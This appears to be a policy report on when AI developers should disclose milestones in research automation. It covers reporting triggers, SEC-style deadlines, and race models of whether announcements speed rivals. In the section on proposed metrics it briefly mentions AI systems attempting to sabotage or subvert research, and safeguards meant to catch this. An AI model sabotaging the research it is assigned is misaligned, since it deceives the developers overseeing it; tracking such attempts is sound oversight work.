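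Spending on AI is easy to audit but depends on prices. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) says that OpenAI's November report put the figure at $2,400, and that the heaviest users reached $23,000. A threshold of $1,000 a day would have caught this rise, but a price cut could later hide an equally large rise in use.

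None of these measures is proportional to the speed of research. If AI does a share *p* of the work in almost no time, a project whose tasks must be done one after another takes 1 − *p* of its original time, so it goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. It goes twice as fast at 50% automation, ten times as fast at 90% and twenty times as fast at 95%, so going from 90% to 95% doubles the speed. Real speed-ups would be smaller because AI needs time and computing power too. Still, a trigger based on the share of work that AI does should have several levels, placed closer together near the top.

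### Fourteen metrics

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics to track how far AI has automated research, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still oversee the work. They do not try to choose the best trigger for a report.

| Where the data comes from | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's performance on research tasks; its performance compared with people and mixed teams; whether safeguards catch an AI told to sabotage research; misaligned behaviour; gains in computing efficiency |
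| Surveys | Staff views on AI's usefulness; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; AI's attempts to subvert research |
| Company records | The number of researchers and spread of their performance; the division of computing power; computing's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

They suggest that governments develop confidential reporting for four of these: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, its attempts to subvert research, how computing power is divided, and computing's share of research spending. Governments might then publish only industry-wide totals. Details of major decisions and computing use could reveal a company's strategy. Reports of an AI sabotaging experiments could expose weaknesses and damage confidence in the company's products. Computing's share of spending is less sensitive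 because it reveals little about methods or capabilities.

Chan and colleagues expect each metric to fail in some circumstances. A company might keep hiring while AI takes over its research, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable until AI can do those too. Staff may overestimate how much a new tool helps, then underestimate its help once they are used to it. If a company counts more sabotage attempts by its AI, the AI may be behaving worse or the company's monitoring may have improved.

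Looking at several metrics together can narrow down the explanations for a change in any one of them. If AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while defects in its work become more common, the company has a problem that neither figure would establish alone. A rise in the share of spending that goes to computing looks more like automation if internal inference is also growing, and more like a large training run if it isn't.

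Chan and colleagues acknowledge that most of the metrics record automation that has already happened. They also do not specify what value of any metric should prompt action. In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues observed that Anthropic and OpenAI had both published figures on automation, but that neither had proposed levels at which those figures would trigger limits.

Anthropic's figures show why someone needs to choose the levels in advance. In August, Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's research and development, meaning it did most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. AI was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work. A rule that applied once AI did "half of research" would already cover Anthropic if collaboration counted, but not if AI had to lead. A company that could choose the definition after seeing its numbers could pick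 one that let it avoid reporting.

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of research and asks the staff responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. A law could require a report after repeated failures. These reports would reveal a loss of human understanding that figures on computing power can miss, but not a breakthrough that the staff understood.

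### Testing the triggers on OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's November report shows how much the choice of trigger matters. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

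| Possible trigger | Would it have fired by October 2026? |
|---|---|
| Agents complete 40% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided | Yes, at 46% |
| Agents complete 50% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided | No |
| Agents complete 40% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided | No, at 35% |
| Success passes 50% in any type of work | Yes, in monitoring |
| Success passes 50% in every type of work | No, because of the code for running models |
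| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubles within a year | Yes, in seven months |
| The company has an automated research intern | Yes, in September, by OpenAI's own account |
| The company has an automated AI researcher | No |
| OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement | These figures cannot settle it |

The last row is awkward for a law that relies on safety frameworks. An AI that monitors training runs very well but fails at three-quarters of another common task has an unusual mix of skills for a mid-career engineer, so reasonable people could disagree about whether it is equivalent to one.

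Raising the threshold for two-to-four-hour tasks from 40% to 50% would change the answer from yes to no and delay the report. If the success rate rose steadily, it gained about 3.3 percentage points a month, passed 40% in August and would pass 50% in November, about three months later. Using longer tasks would have a similar effect, since the success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks in October was about the same as the rate for two-to-four-hour tasks in early summer.

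How a company counts successes could matter more than the threshold. In its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task had succeeded, and it left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Suppose it did the same in October and one in five outcomes was uncertain. Of 1,000 tasks, 800 would count and 368 of those would be successes, which gives 46%. The true rate could be anywhere from about 37%, below both thresholds, if all 200 uncertain tasks had failed, to about 57%, above both, if they had all succeeded.

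The word "unaided" has an even larger effect. OpenAI reported in September that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. If that was still true in October, a 35% unaided rate would mean agents succeeded at more than 70% of these tasks when people were allowed to help. A company could switch between the two figures by changing a definition in its methods section.

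Finally, the average success rate depends on which tasks researchers give the agents. If 40% of an agent's tasks were monitoring and 60% were writing code to run models, OpenAI's rates would give an average of 47%. Reversing the proportions would raise it to 57% without any improvement in the AI. The average can also understate improvement, and probably does at OpenAI, where researchers are giving agents more complex work as the agents improve. This holds down the success rate and could keep a milestone from triggering a report. A regulator could address both problems by setting a standard mix of tasks and changing it only once a year.

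### Joining triggers with "or"

Every trigger misses some milestones, so a law could set several and require a report when any one of them is met. Adding triggers catches more milestones but also produces more false alarms.

Suppose a law has three triggers. Each trigger has a 10% chance of firing in a quarter when a company reaches no milestone, and a 40% chance of missing a milestone when the company reaches one. If the triggers' errors are independent, the possible rules compare as follows.

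| A report is due when | Chance of a false alarm in a quarter | Chance of missing a milestone |
|---|---|---|
| One chosen trigger fires | 10% | 40% |
| Any of the three fires ("or") | 27% | 6% |
| At least two of the three fire | 3% | 35% |
| All three fire ("and") | 0.1% | 78% |

With five companies and one milestone in a year, the "or" rule would produce about five false alarms and would very probably catch the milestone. A single trigger would produce about two false alarms and miss the milestone four times in ten. Five unnecessary notices are a small burden if each is a page long and a regulator can resolve it with a few questions. They do more harm if every notice goes to the public, because readers who have seen five false alarms may ignore the sixth notice.

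The numbers are invented, and real triggers would not be independent. If a company used the same success rates to decide whether a model had crossed its framework threshold, whether it counted as a research intern and how much work was automated, one error in the classifier could make all three results wrong. An "or" rule would then catch few milestones that a single trigger would miss. The rule works best when the triggers use different evidence, such as a test of the model, a record of computing use and the judgement of staff.

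A law could also require more triggers for some consequences than for others. Any one trigger might be enough for a short notice, while an inspection or a pause in internal use might require two. In the notice, the company could name the trigger and give the measurement, such as 46% against a threshold of 40%, so that readers could see how far the result exceeded the threshold.

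## How soon a report should be due

ARI took its deadline for reporting after a trigger, four business days, from US securities law. Since 2004, public companies have had that long to tell investors about events such as a change of auditor or the departure of a senior executive. The requirement has also covered serious cyberattacks since December 2023. The cyberattack rule is the closest model for a milestone rule, because a company often has to investigate before it knows whether it has anything to report.

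### How a current report works

A current report is due soon after a specified event, while a periodic report covers a whole quarter or year. Public companies file current reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 8-K, which has a numbered item for each kind of event. Item 1.05, for cybersecurity incidents, works in four steps:

1. The company discovers an incident, but the four days do not start yet.
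2. It decides whether the incident is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. It must decide "without unreasonable delay".
3. If the incident is material, the company files a report within four business days of that decision. It describes what happened and the likely effect on the business, but it can leave out technical details that would hamper its response.
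4. If the company does not yet have some of the required information, it says so, and files an amendment within four business days of getting it.

A company has to file only once it decides that an incident is material, so the rule's effect depends heavily on what counts as unreasonable delay in deciding. The SEC (2023) gave examples when it adopted the rule. A board committee may not put off its meeting beyond the time it normally takes to convene. A company may not change its procedures to give itself longer to assess an incident, and it may not wait to learn the full extent of the damage if it already knows enough to see that the incident is material.

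The Attorney General can postpone publication for up to 30 days, and then for up to another 30, if publishing would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. In extraordinary circumstances, a risk to national security can justify a final delay of up to 60 days, for a maximum of 120. ComplianceHub's *SEC Cybersecurity Rules* names AT&T as the only company known to have used this provision. AT&T reported in July 2024 that hackers had stolen phone and text-message records for nearly all its customers.

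Some companies and trade groups asked the SEC to let them report attacks in their quarterly filings instead. The SEC refused because a company with an incident early in the quarter would then report at about the same time as a company with a similar incident late in the quarter, despite having known about it for weeks or months longer. California's quarterly summaries have the same weakness.

### What companies have filed

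Companies have generally filed quickly. *Lessons Learned* (2025), a review of the rule's first year by the law firm Debevoise, covers 26 companies that filed under Item 1.05. The median company filed 4.5 business days after detecting the incident, though the deadline ran only from the later decision. The mean was 7.88 days because a few companies took much longer. These figures suggest that companies did not widely abuse the open-ended second step, but they leave out any company that put off its decision and never filed.

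The early reports contained little information. Only seven of the 26 companies identified a material impact in their first filing, and two more did so later. The SEC had expected most companies to know the financial effects by the time a report was due, but Debevoise (2024) found that this had not happened in the first 100 days. Bloomberg Law's *2024’s SEC Cybersecurity 8-Ks* (2025) also found that companies reported quickly but gave minimal detail. Half of the 26 later amended their reports. One corrected its report to attribute the attack to a criminal group instead of a foreign state.

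Some companies were filing under Item 1.05, which is mandatory for material incidents, before they had decided that an incident was material. In *Disclosure of Cybersecurity Incidents Determined To Be Material and Other Cybersecurity Incidents* (2024), Gerding, then head of the SEC division that reviews company filings, asked them to report such incidents under Item 8.01, a voluntary item for other events. Companies followed his advice. Before his statement in May 2024, 17 companies had used the mandatory item and six the voluntary one. In the rest of that year, nine used the mandatory item and 28 the voluntary one. Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025) also found that recent mandatory reports gave more detail about which systems and data the attackers had reached.

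ComplianceHub (2026) reports that by May 2026, 29 companies had filed under the mandatory item, 50 under the voluntary one and five under both. About nine in ten of the companies that filed voluntarily had not filed a mandatory report. Many of their incidents may have been minor, but a company does not have to announce that it has judged an incident immaterial, so investors can't always tell whether it has done so or is still investigating.

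The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) says that the rule, combined with strong enforcement, "seems to have worked". The filings support this more for how quickly companies reported than for what they reported. The role of enforcement is doubtful, because by May 2026 the SEC had not brought a case over a late or inadequate report under Item 1.05. It had pressed companies in other ways, though, including 14 letters in mid-2024 that questioned their filings.

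In SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking*, filed in May 2025, financial trade groups asked the SEC to rescind the rule, Item 1.05, partly because ransomware gangs were using the disclosure duty to pressure victims. They asked again in April 2026, and the rule was still in force the following month. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Rulemaking Updates* (2026), the SEC has also proposed letting companies file periodic reports every six months instead of every three. ARI based its quarterly filings on the existing three-month form. If Congress adopted the longer interval for AI, a milestone that did not trigger a current report could stay out of the filings for up to six months.

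### When the clock starts

Unlike the SEC, ARI would start the four business days at "discovery of a material shift" in research automation, so a company could not gain time by postponing a formal decision. But the company could still dispute when it discovered a shift that its staff noticed only gradually. ARI's blueprint is also inconsistent, because its summary table counts the four days from the change itself.

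Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a company starts using a model that can automate much of its research. A week later, researchers notice that the model is finishing projects that used to need a team. On 15 March a scheduled test confirms a large improvement, and on 19 April a safety committee decides that the change is material.

| Clock starts with | Date | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| The change itself | 1 March | 5 March |
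| The first signs | 8 March | 12 March |
| The test result | 15 March | 19 March |
| The committee's decision | 19 April | 23 April |

The same four-day deadline produces due dates seven weeks apart, depending on which event starts the clock. If the clock started with the change in capability, the company would be late before anyone had noticed the change. Starting with the first signs would be fairer, but an inspector would have trouble proving when they appeared, and staff might avoid putting their impressions in writing. An inspector can check the date of a test result, but if that date started the clock, the company could delay the test. The law would therefore also have to require testing on a fixed schedule and soon after internal use begins. The SEC's examples of unreasonable delay would apply well here too. A company should not be able to cancel a scheduled test, or change how it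 scores a test after seeing the results.

Gradual improvement could also go unreported. If the share of research computing that AI uses on its own rises by three percentage points a month, the company could call each month's rise immaterial and never report the 18-point gain over six months. The SEC faced a similar problem with hackers who make many small attacks, and it defined an incident to include "a series of related unauthorized occurrences". SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) objects that companies cannot tell which attacks are related or over what period to count them. An AI rule could avoid this dispute by measuring the total change since the company's last report.

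The Social Science Research Council wants a new AI item on Form 8-K. A company would report when an AI failure or change had a meaningful effect on its operations, customers, compliance or financial results. This trigger would suit a lender whose AI misprices loans, but it would suit a capability milestone less well, because a developer could automate much of its research well before doing so affected its customers or accounts.

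### The deadlines side by side

Legislators could copy several existing deadlines, but most of them are for reporting incidents. The Paypers gives the main state deadlines as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Europe's Code of Practice sets deadlines by type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

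| Rule or proposal | What the company reports | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious incident | 2 to 15 days |
| SEC's Item 1.05 | A material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days from the decision |
| EU AI Act | A model that passes the computing threshold | 2 weeks |
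| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | A summary of risks from internal use | Normally every 3 months |
| Delaney and colleagues' standard | A riskier internal model whose safety case no longer holds | 14 days |
| ARI's blueprint | A material shift in research automation | 4 business days from discovery |

Only ARI's proposal sets a deadline for a change in research automation as such.

Deadlines for reporting incidents are short partly because a quick warning can limit the damage, for instance by letting other companies block the same attack. A capability milestone may have no victims to warn, so the case for a short deadline depends instead on how much the company can do with the model before anyone outside knows about it.

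Some older US rules set different deadlines for different recipients. The SEC describes a telecommunications rule under which a company had seven business days to tell the Secret Service and the FBI about a breach of customer records. It then had to wait another seven business days before telling customers or the public. Medical companies have up to 60 days to notify patients whose records they have exposed. AI companies could similarly report milestones to the government first and publish them later.

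### What a delay lets through

Suppose AI makes a company's research *m* times as fast as before. During a delay of *d* days, the company makes as much progress as it would have made in *m* × *d* days at the old pace. Four business days usually span a weekend, when AI can keep working, so they count here as six calendar days. Six months count as 182 days.

| Delay | *m* = 1 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
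| 4 business days | 6 days | 12 days | 24 days |
| 15 days | 15 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 180 days | 360 days |
| 6 months | 182 days | 364 days | 728 days |

The calculation assumes that the full speed-up starts on the first day and stays constant. If *m* rose steadily from 2 to 4 over 90 days, its average would be 3 and the company would make 270 days of progress. The result also depends on what *m* measures. The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* speeds up algorithmic progress fourfold but only about doubles the overall pace, so the middle column is the better guide to how far that company's models would improve. The table shows how much progress outsiders would not know about, but it does not estimate how much of that progress a prompt report would prevent.

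METR's November estimate for Anthropic was a speed-up of between 1.3 and 3 times. At that rate, a 15-day delay would allow as much progress as about 20 to 45 days without the speed-up, and a 90-day delay would allow as much as 117 to 270 days.

Most of the benefit comes from ending quarterly reporting. At *m* = 4, cutting the longest wait from 90 days to 15 removes 300 days of unreported progress, while a further cut to four business days removes only 36 more. A milestone reached at a random point in the quarter would wait 45 days on average, which would still leave 180 days of progress unreported.

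When a deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. If a company takes 30 days to decide that a change is material and then files within four business days, the total delay is 36 days with a weekend included, or 144 days of progress at *m* = 4. A 15-day deadline that ran from discovery would allow only 60 days of progress. The 15-day deadline is therefore stricter whenever the company needs more than nine days to decide.

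A security exception could matter more than the deadline itself. Officials could argue that almost any milestone in research automation affects national security. If the Attorney General used the full 120 days, the public would wait about as long as it does for news of the superhuman coder in *AI 2027*. At *m* = 4, a 120-day delay covers 480 days of progress. Congress could limit the harm by letting the Attorney General postpone publication but not the report to the regulator.

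### A short notice, then the details

A fast report will sometimes be wrong. The SEC accepted that some incidents would look material at first and turn out not to be, because it expected investors to lose more from a long delay. For research automation, the harm from waiting for certainty grows with *m*. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm its first notice about Astra. At *m* = 4, a wait that long would allow 100 days' worth of progress.

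A law can get both speed and accuracy by requiring the report in two parts. The first would be a short notice, due within four business days of a test result that crosses the reporting threshold. In it, the company would name the capability, give the measurement and state whether staff are already using the model, all of which it should know as soon as it has the result. It would also list what it does not yet know. In the second part, due perhaps 30 days after the result, the company would explain the tests, the likely causes of the change, and any new safeguards.

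The SEC's experience suggests that the notice should require specific figures, since companies that could describe an incident in general terms often did. The notice should also be clearly marked as preliminary because, as Gerding said, readers may otherwise mistake an unconfirmed event for a confirmed one. The second report should be compulsory even if the first turns out to be a false alarm, so that readers aren't left guessing, as they are after many voluntary cyber warnings. Europe's Code of Practice already works in stages, with updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. A new capability has no such end point, so a milestone law would need to set a fixed date for the final report.

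ARI's protection for good-faith mistakes would suit the first notice, but it should not excuse a statement the company knows to be false. In 2021 the bank Flagstar told investors it had no evidence that hackers had reached customer information. According to the SEC, Flagstar had learned the day before that hackers had stolen some. The bank later paid $3.5 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

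In the earlier example, the company would send its notice by 19 March, four business days after the test. Its full report would be due on 14 April, five days before the safety committee reached a decision. The company would therefore have to report that the question was still open and amend the report afterwards. The regulator would still hear 35 days earlier than under a rule that waited for the committee. If the model had doubled the speed of research, the company would make as much progress in those 35 days as it previously made in 70.

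## Whether announcements speed up rivals

If a company has to publish a notice within four business days of a test, its competitors will learn the result soon after the company does, which could affect them in three ways. Suppose the company announces that its agents now complete 60% of its research tasks unaided, while a rival's agents complete 40%. The rival learns that 60% is achievable, an effect known as proof of possibility. It also learns that it is behind, which puts pressure on it to work faster or take more risks. If the company adds that most of the gain came from training its agents on longer tasks, the rival also learns where to direct its own research.

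A notice that leaves out the method gives rivals little direction, but it still shows them that the milestone is possible and puts pressure on them. Proof matters most when people doubt that a goal is achievable. Few frontier developers doubt that AI can take over more of their research, so for this milestone the main worry is pressure.

### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.8, its AI has an 80% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

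Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. With an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given how it expects the others to behave.

In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, each team chooses a safety level of half its capability if it knows only its own capability. If both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The follower is willing to drop all its precautions to win, so the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows.

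| Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Risk of disaster if capabilities are private | Risk if they are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.4 | 20% | 80% |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 20% | 0% |

Public information makes a close race much more dangerous and an uneven one safer. Over all possible pairs of teams, the risk averages 33% with private information and 42% with public information. It would be zero if the teams did not even know their own capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information.

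The result can reverse when teams are less bothered by losing and gain more from cutting corners. If enmity and the maximum capability are both 0.5, the formulas give a risk of 78% with private information and 67% with public information. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when teams don't know even their own capabilities, but a disclosure law could not create that situation because companies test their own models.

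This model holds capabilities fixed, so rivals can't learn anything from an announcement. It covers the pressure an announcement creates, but not the help a follower would get from seeing that a capability is possible and which direction to pursue. The same formula suggests that if the follower narrowed a public lead from 0.8 to 0.5, the risk of disaster would rise from 20% to 50%.

Bostrom later thought that openness about safety measures and goals in AI development was plausibly good in both the short and the long term. Openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities, however, could make the competition so close that no developer could win while using a safety method that slowed it down. Milestone notices disclose capabilities, and he was less sure about the effect of disclosing those than about the effect of disclosing source code or science.

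### When disclosure lowers the danger

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A team that leads by *k* points wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*mk*)), where *m* is called decisiveness. When *m* is low, a small lead barely raises a team's chance of winning, so neither side gains much by cutting corners.

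They find that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, the threshold is a decisiveness (*m*) of 6. At that level, a team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and a team with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95%.

Coming first is probably less decisive than that in today's AI market, since several companies can sell good models at once. Automated research could change this if a small lead let one company improve faster and pull further ahead. Public notices would then be most dangerous when AI is automating research, which is the situation advocates want them for.

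News can also help companies slow down together. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would probably favour a pause if every competitor paused too, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this exchange to introduce a model in which two firms would both like to stop but neither wants to stop first. If each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a long delay, both may race until disaster occurs. If the delay is short enough, both eventually stop. They still go past the point where they should have stopped, but the shorter the delay, the less they overshoot.

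Faster news can also give a firm a reason to wait for its rival to stop first, so a shorter delay does not always help. The model covers news that a firm has stopped, which a milestone report would not normally include. If a company reported reaching 60% automation on Monday and paused the work on Tuesday, its rivals would know about the milestone but not the pause.

### Warnings that competitors also read

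*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) comes closest to modelling a disclosure rule. In its scenario, a laboratory finds solid evidence that its AI model is dangerous. If it warns the public, defenders can reduce the risk of an accident, for example by fixing vulnerable software. But dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, so a competitor may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research, which raises the risk again.

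Laboratories with a valuable lead stay silent more often because they have the most to lose. Competitors know this and discount warnings. In Ding's numerical example, 70% of laboratories with evidence of danger are advanced, compared with only 60% of those that publish a warning. The competitor speeds up after 61% of warnings.

A mandate would remove this discount. If every laboratory with such evidence had to publish it, the competitor would see a 70% chance that the sender was advanced, and in Ding's example it would then always speed up. Mandatory warnings therefore alarm rivals more than voluntary ones with the same content.

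In the example, a public warning lowers the risk of an accident by three percentage points, a confidential one lowers it by two because it reaches fewer defenders, and a competitor that speeds up raises it by four. The last two rows of the table apply these figures to a mandate that every laboratory obeys. The voluntary rows include an outside reward for reporting.

| Rule | Chance that a public warning speeds up the competitor | Overall risk of an accident |
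|---|---|---|
| No warnings | None published | 3.60% |
| Voluntary public warnings | 61% | 3.58% |
| Voluntary warnings, public or confidential | 8% | 3.44% |
| Mandatory public warnings | 100% | 3.80% |
| Mandatory confidential warnings | None published | 3.20% |

Ding invented the numbers, and the ranking depends on them. With these figures, a public mandate would be better than a confidential one only if the public warning lowered the risk by more than six points, three times as much as the confidential warning would. A reduction that large is unlikely for a software flaw, which a few engineers can fix, but more plausible for automated research, where the useful responses may be laws and treaties that officials cannot adopt alone.

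Ding also finds that voluntary warnings always lower the risk if a laboratory's only reward for warning is a smaller chance of an accident that would hurt it too. Such a laboratory would stay silent if it expected its warning to do more harm than good. Fines for silence, or publicity that made warnings profitable, would remove this safeguard.

### How people respond to falling behind

In all of these models, competitors calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers, who chose between safe and unsafe development over several rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end.

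The clearest finding from the 338 players in the main analysis was that an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafe development in the next round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

Fernández Domingos and Han found both results through exploratory analysis, after the data failed to support their preregistered hypotheses. They also did not compare players who could see their opponents' choices with players who couldn't, so the experiment doesn't show that secrecy would have made anyone safer. It does suggest that a notice about a rival's recklessness could create more pressure than one about its progress. A company reporting that staff now check only 5% of its AI's work would be giving both kinds of news.

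### The atomic bomb and later races

The usual historical comparison is the Manhattan Project, which Kokotajlo cites. Soviet intelligence had sources inside it, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs. The AI Futures Project essay states, without giving a source, that Stalin knew more about the project than Congress did.

The secrecy around the atomic bomb project also helped reveal it. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov looked in American and British journals for new work on nuclear fission and found almost none. He inferred that the leading physicists had gone to work on a weapon, and he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. A frontier developer that stopped publishing figures on research automation could send its rivals a similar signal.

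These facts support the view that a capable government will find out anyway, but they don't show that announcements are harmless. The Soviet programme stayed fairly small while Stalin knew about the American one only from spies. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, he set up a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria with far greater resources. The bombing had publicly proved that the weapon worked and made the Soviet Union's weakness obvious. The US government also gave the Soviets direction that August by publishing the Smyth Report, an official account of the project that described its main methods for producing bomb material.

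Another explanation for the timing is that the war with Germany had ended in May, which freed people and industry for other work. A destroyed city is also far stronger evidence than a one-page notice. The case does show that a rival who already knows a secret can still speed up when it becomes public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues collect other examples, some of which suggest the opposite. The United States built the first atomic bomb partly because it feared a German one. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union had hundreds of long-range missiles. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had only four, while it had 40 itself. By 1965 the United States had built more than 1,000.

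Accurate public information might have calmed both races, but news of Sputnik intensified the space race. The Soviet launch in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to give new priority to a delayed American satellite project, and the United States put its first satellite into orbit four months later. By contrast, South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race with its neighbours.

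Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the number of cases on each side means little. The missile case does show an advantage of a mandatory rule over voluntary announcements. If every company must report milestones, competitors can take a company's silence as a sign that it hasn't reached one. Under a voluntary system they have to guess, and they may imagine a lead that doesn't exist.

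Drug development is a more ordinary race and offers many more cases. Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, hypothesizes that news of a competitor's early success can deter a company or spur it on, depending on the competitor's strength. Deterrence is probably weaker in AI because a drug company can move to another disease, while an AI developer has no comparable alternative to frontier models.

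### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the reasoning model that preceded o3. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model 69 days later. DeepSeek released the full version, R1, on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1 was announced. R1 roughly matched o1 on several mathematics and programming tests.

All three effects could have helped DeepSeek. OpenAI's results showed that the approach worked. OpenAI also said that it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning, and that results got better with more of this training and more computation per answer. Because o1 was a product, it also put commercial pressure on other developers.

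DeepSeek had other advantages, however. In February 2024, seven months before o1, it had published the reinforcement learning method it later used for R1. By December it also had a strong new base model, V3. Press reports about OpenAI's work on reasoning had circulated since late 2023, so DeepSeek may have started its own work on reasoning well before the announcement. OpenAI later said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained models on the output of OpenAI's models, which would have required access to a product, not just news of it.

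Sixty-nine days is very little time to build such a model from nothing, so either DeepSeek was already working on one or the method was easy to copy once OpenAI had hinted at it. The interval is therefore a poor estimate of how much a milestone notice would help a competitor. OpenAI released test results, a general description of the method and a working product, whereas a notice would contain at most the test results.

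### Do rivals already race at full speed?

Kokotajlo claims that rivals already race about as hard as they can, and he also points to espionage. In September 2025 he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that security staff at AI companies had said the companies were "probably penetrated by the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] already". This is second-hand, but the staff he cites are responsible for keeping spies out.

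Even if he is right that China would learn nothing new from a notice, other American companies could learn a good deal. They depend on rumours, job interviews and published results, and developers of open models often have weaker connections than the largest companies. Because anyone can download an open model, helping its developer catch up could also help criminals and hostile governments.

Companies do follow one another closely, though. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company heard a rumour on 1 September 2026 that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous questions in mathematics. It put its newest internal model to work on all those still open. About 88 hours after the first agents started, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.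 Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort cost "millions of dollars", and that Altman said it began after OpenAI heard about the success of Anthropic's models. "We were curious if ours could do it too," he said.

The rumour was wrong. An Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had solved a related problem about a simpler set of equations. News that a result is possible can therefore speed up a rival even when the news is false, as long as the rival believes it. Whether OpenAI also learned which approach to take is disputed. Buckmaster questioned whether it had followed a line of research it learned about from his and Alpöge's work, while OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of that work until it was public.

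Both sides of the argument can use this case. The news reached OpenAI before anybody had published anything, so OpenAI might have learned little from a formal notice. But it moved thousands of agents to a new task within days, which means it had not already been pursuing that goal as hard as it could. Its own model had also just improved sharply, which gave it another reason to act, and it might have tried the same problems a few weeks later without the rumour.

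The evidence from hacking is weaker. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, OpenAI expanded a programme that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools. But the programme had existed since February, and Ding notes that one cannot tell from public records whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

Kokotajlo's claim is most convincing when applied to a company's total effort. A developer that already buys every chip it can get won't find many more because of a notice. But it can move chips from serving customers to research. If 40% of its chips are doing research, raising that share to 50% increases its research computing by a quarter. Charnock and colleagues warn that if one company publicly reveals a large shift of computing power to internal use, competitors may feel compelled to accelerate their own automated research.

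Companies can also speed up by dropping precautions. A developer that pauses training or cancels a release as a precaution, as OpenAI did in 2026, could move faster than it does, and news that a rival had automated its research might persuade it to resume sooner. So the claim that everyone is already at full speed is least true of the most careful companies, and a notice could do the most harm among them.

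### Which remedies reduce which effects

| Remedy | Proof of possibility | Direction | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out the method | Little change | Large reduction | Little change |
| Leave out the company's name | Little change | Small reduction | Little change |
| Publish after a delay | Postponed | Postponed | Postponed |
| Tell only the government | Large reduction, unless the news leaks | Large reduction, unless the news leaks | Large reduction, unless the news leaks |

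Keeping the company anonymous is the weakest remedy, because every company that did not reach the milestone still learns that it is behind. An anonymous notice could increase the pressure, since competitors may overestimate their unknown rival, as the US Air Force overestimated Soviet missiles. Anonymity would give competitors slightly less direction, because they would not know whose recent papers and job advertisements to study for clues.

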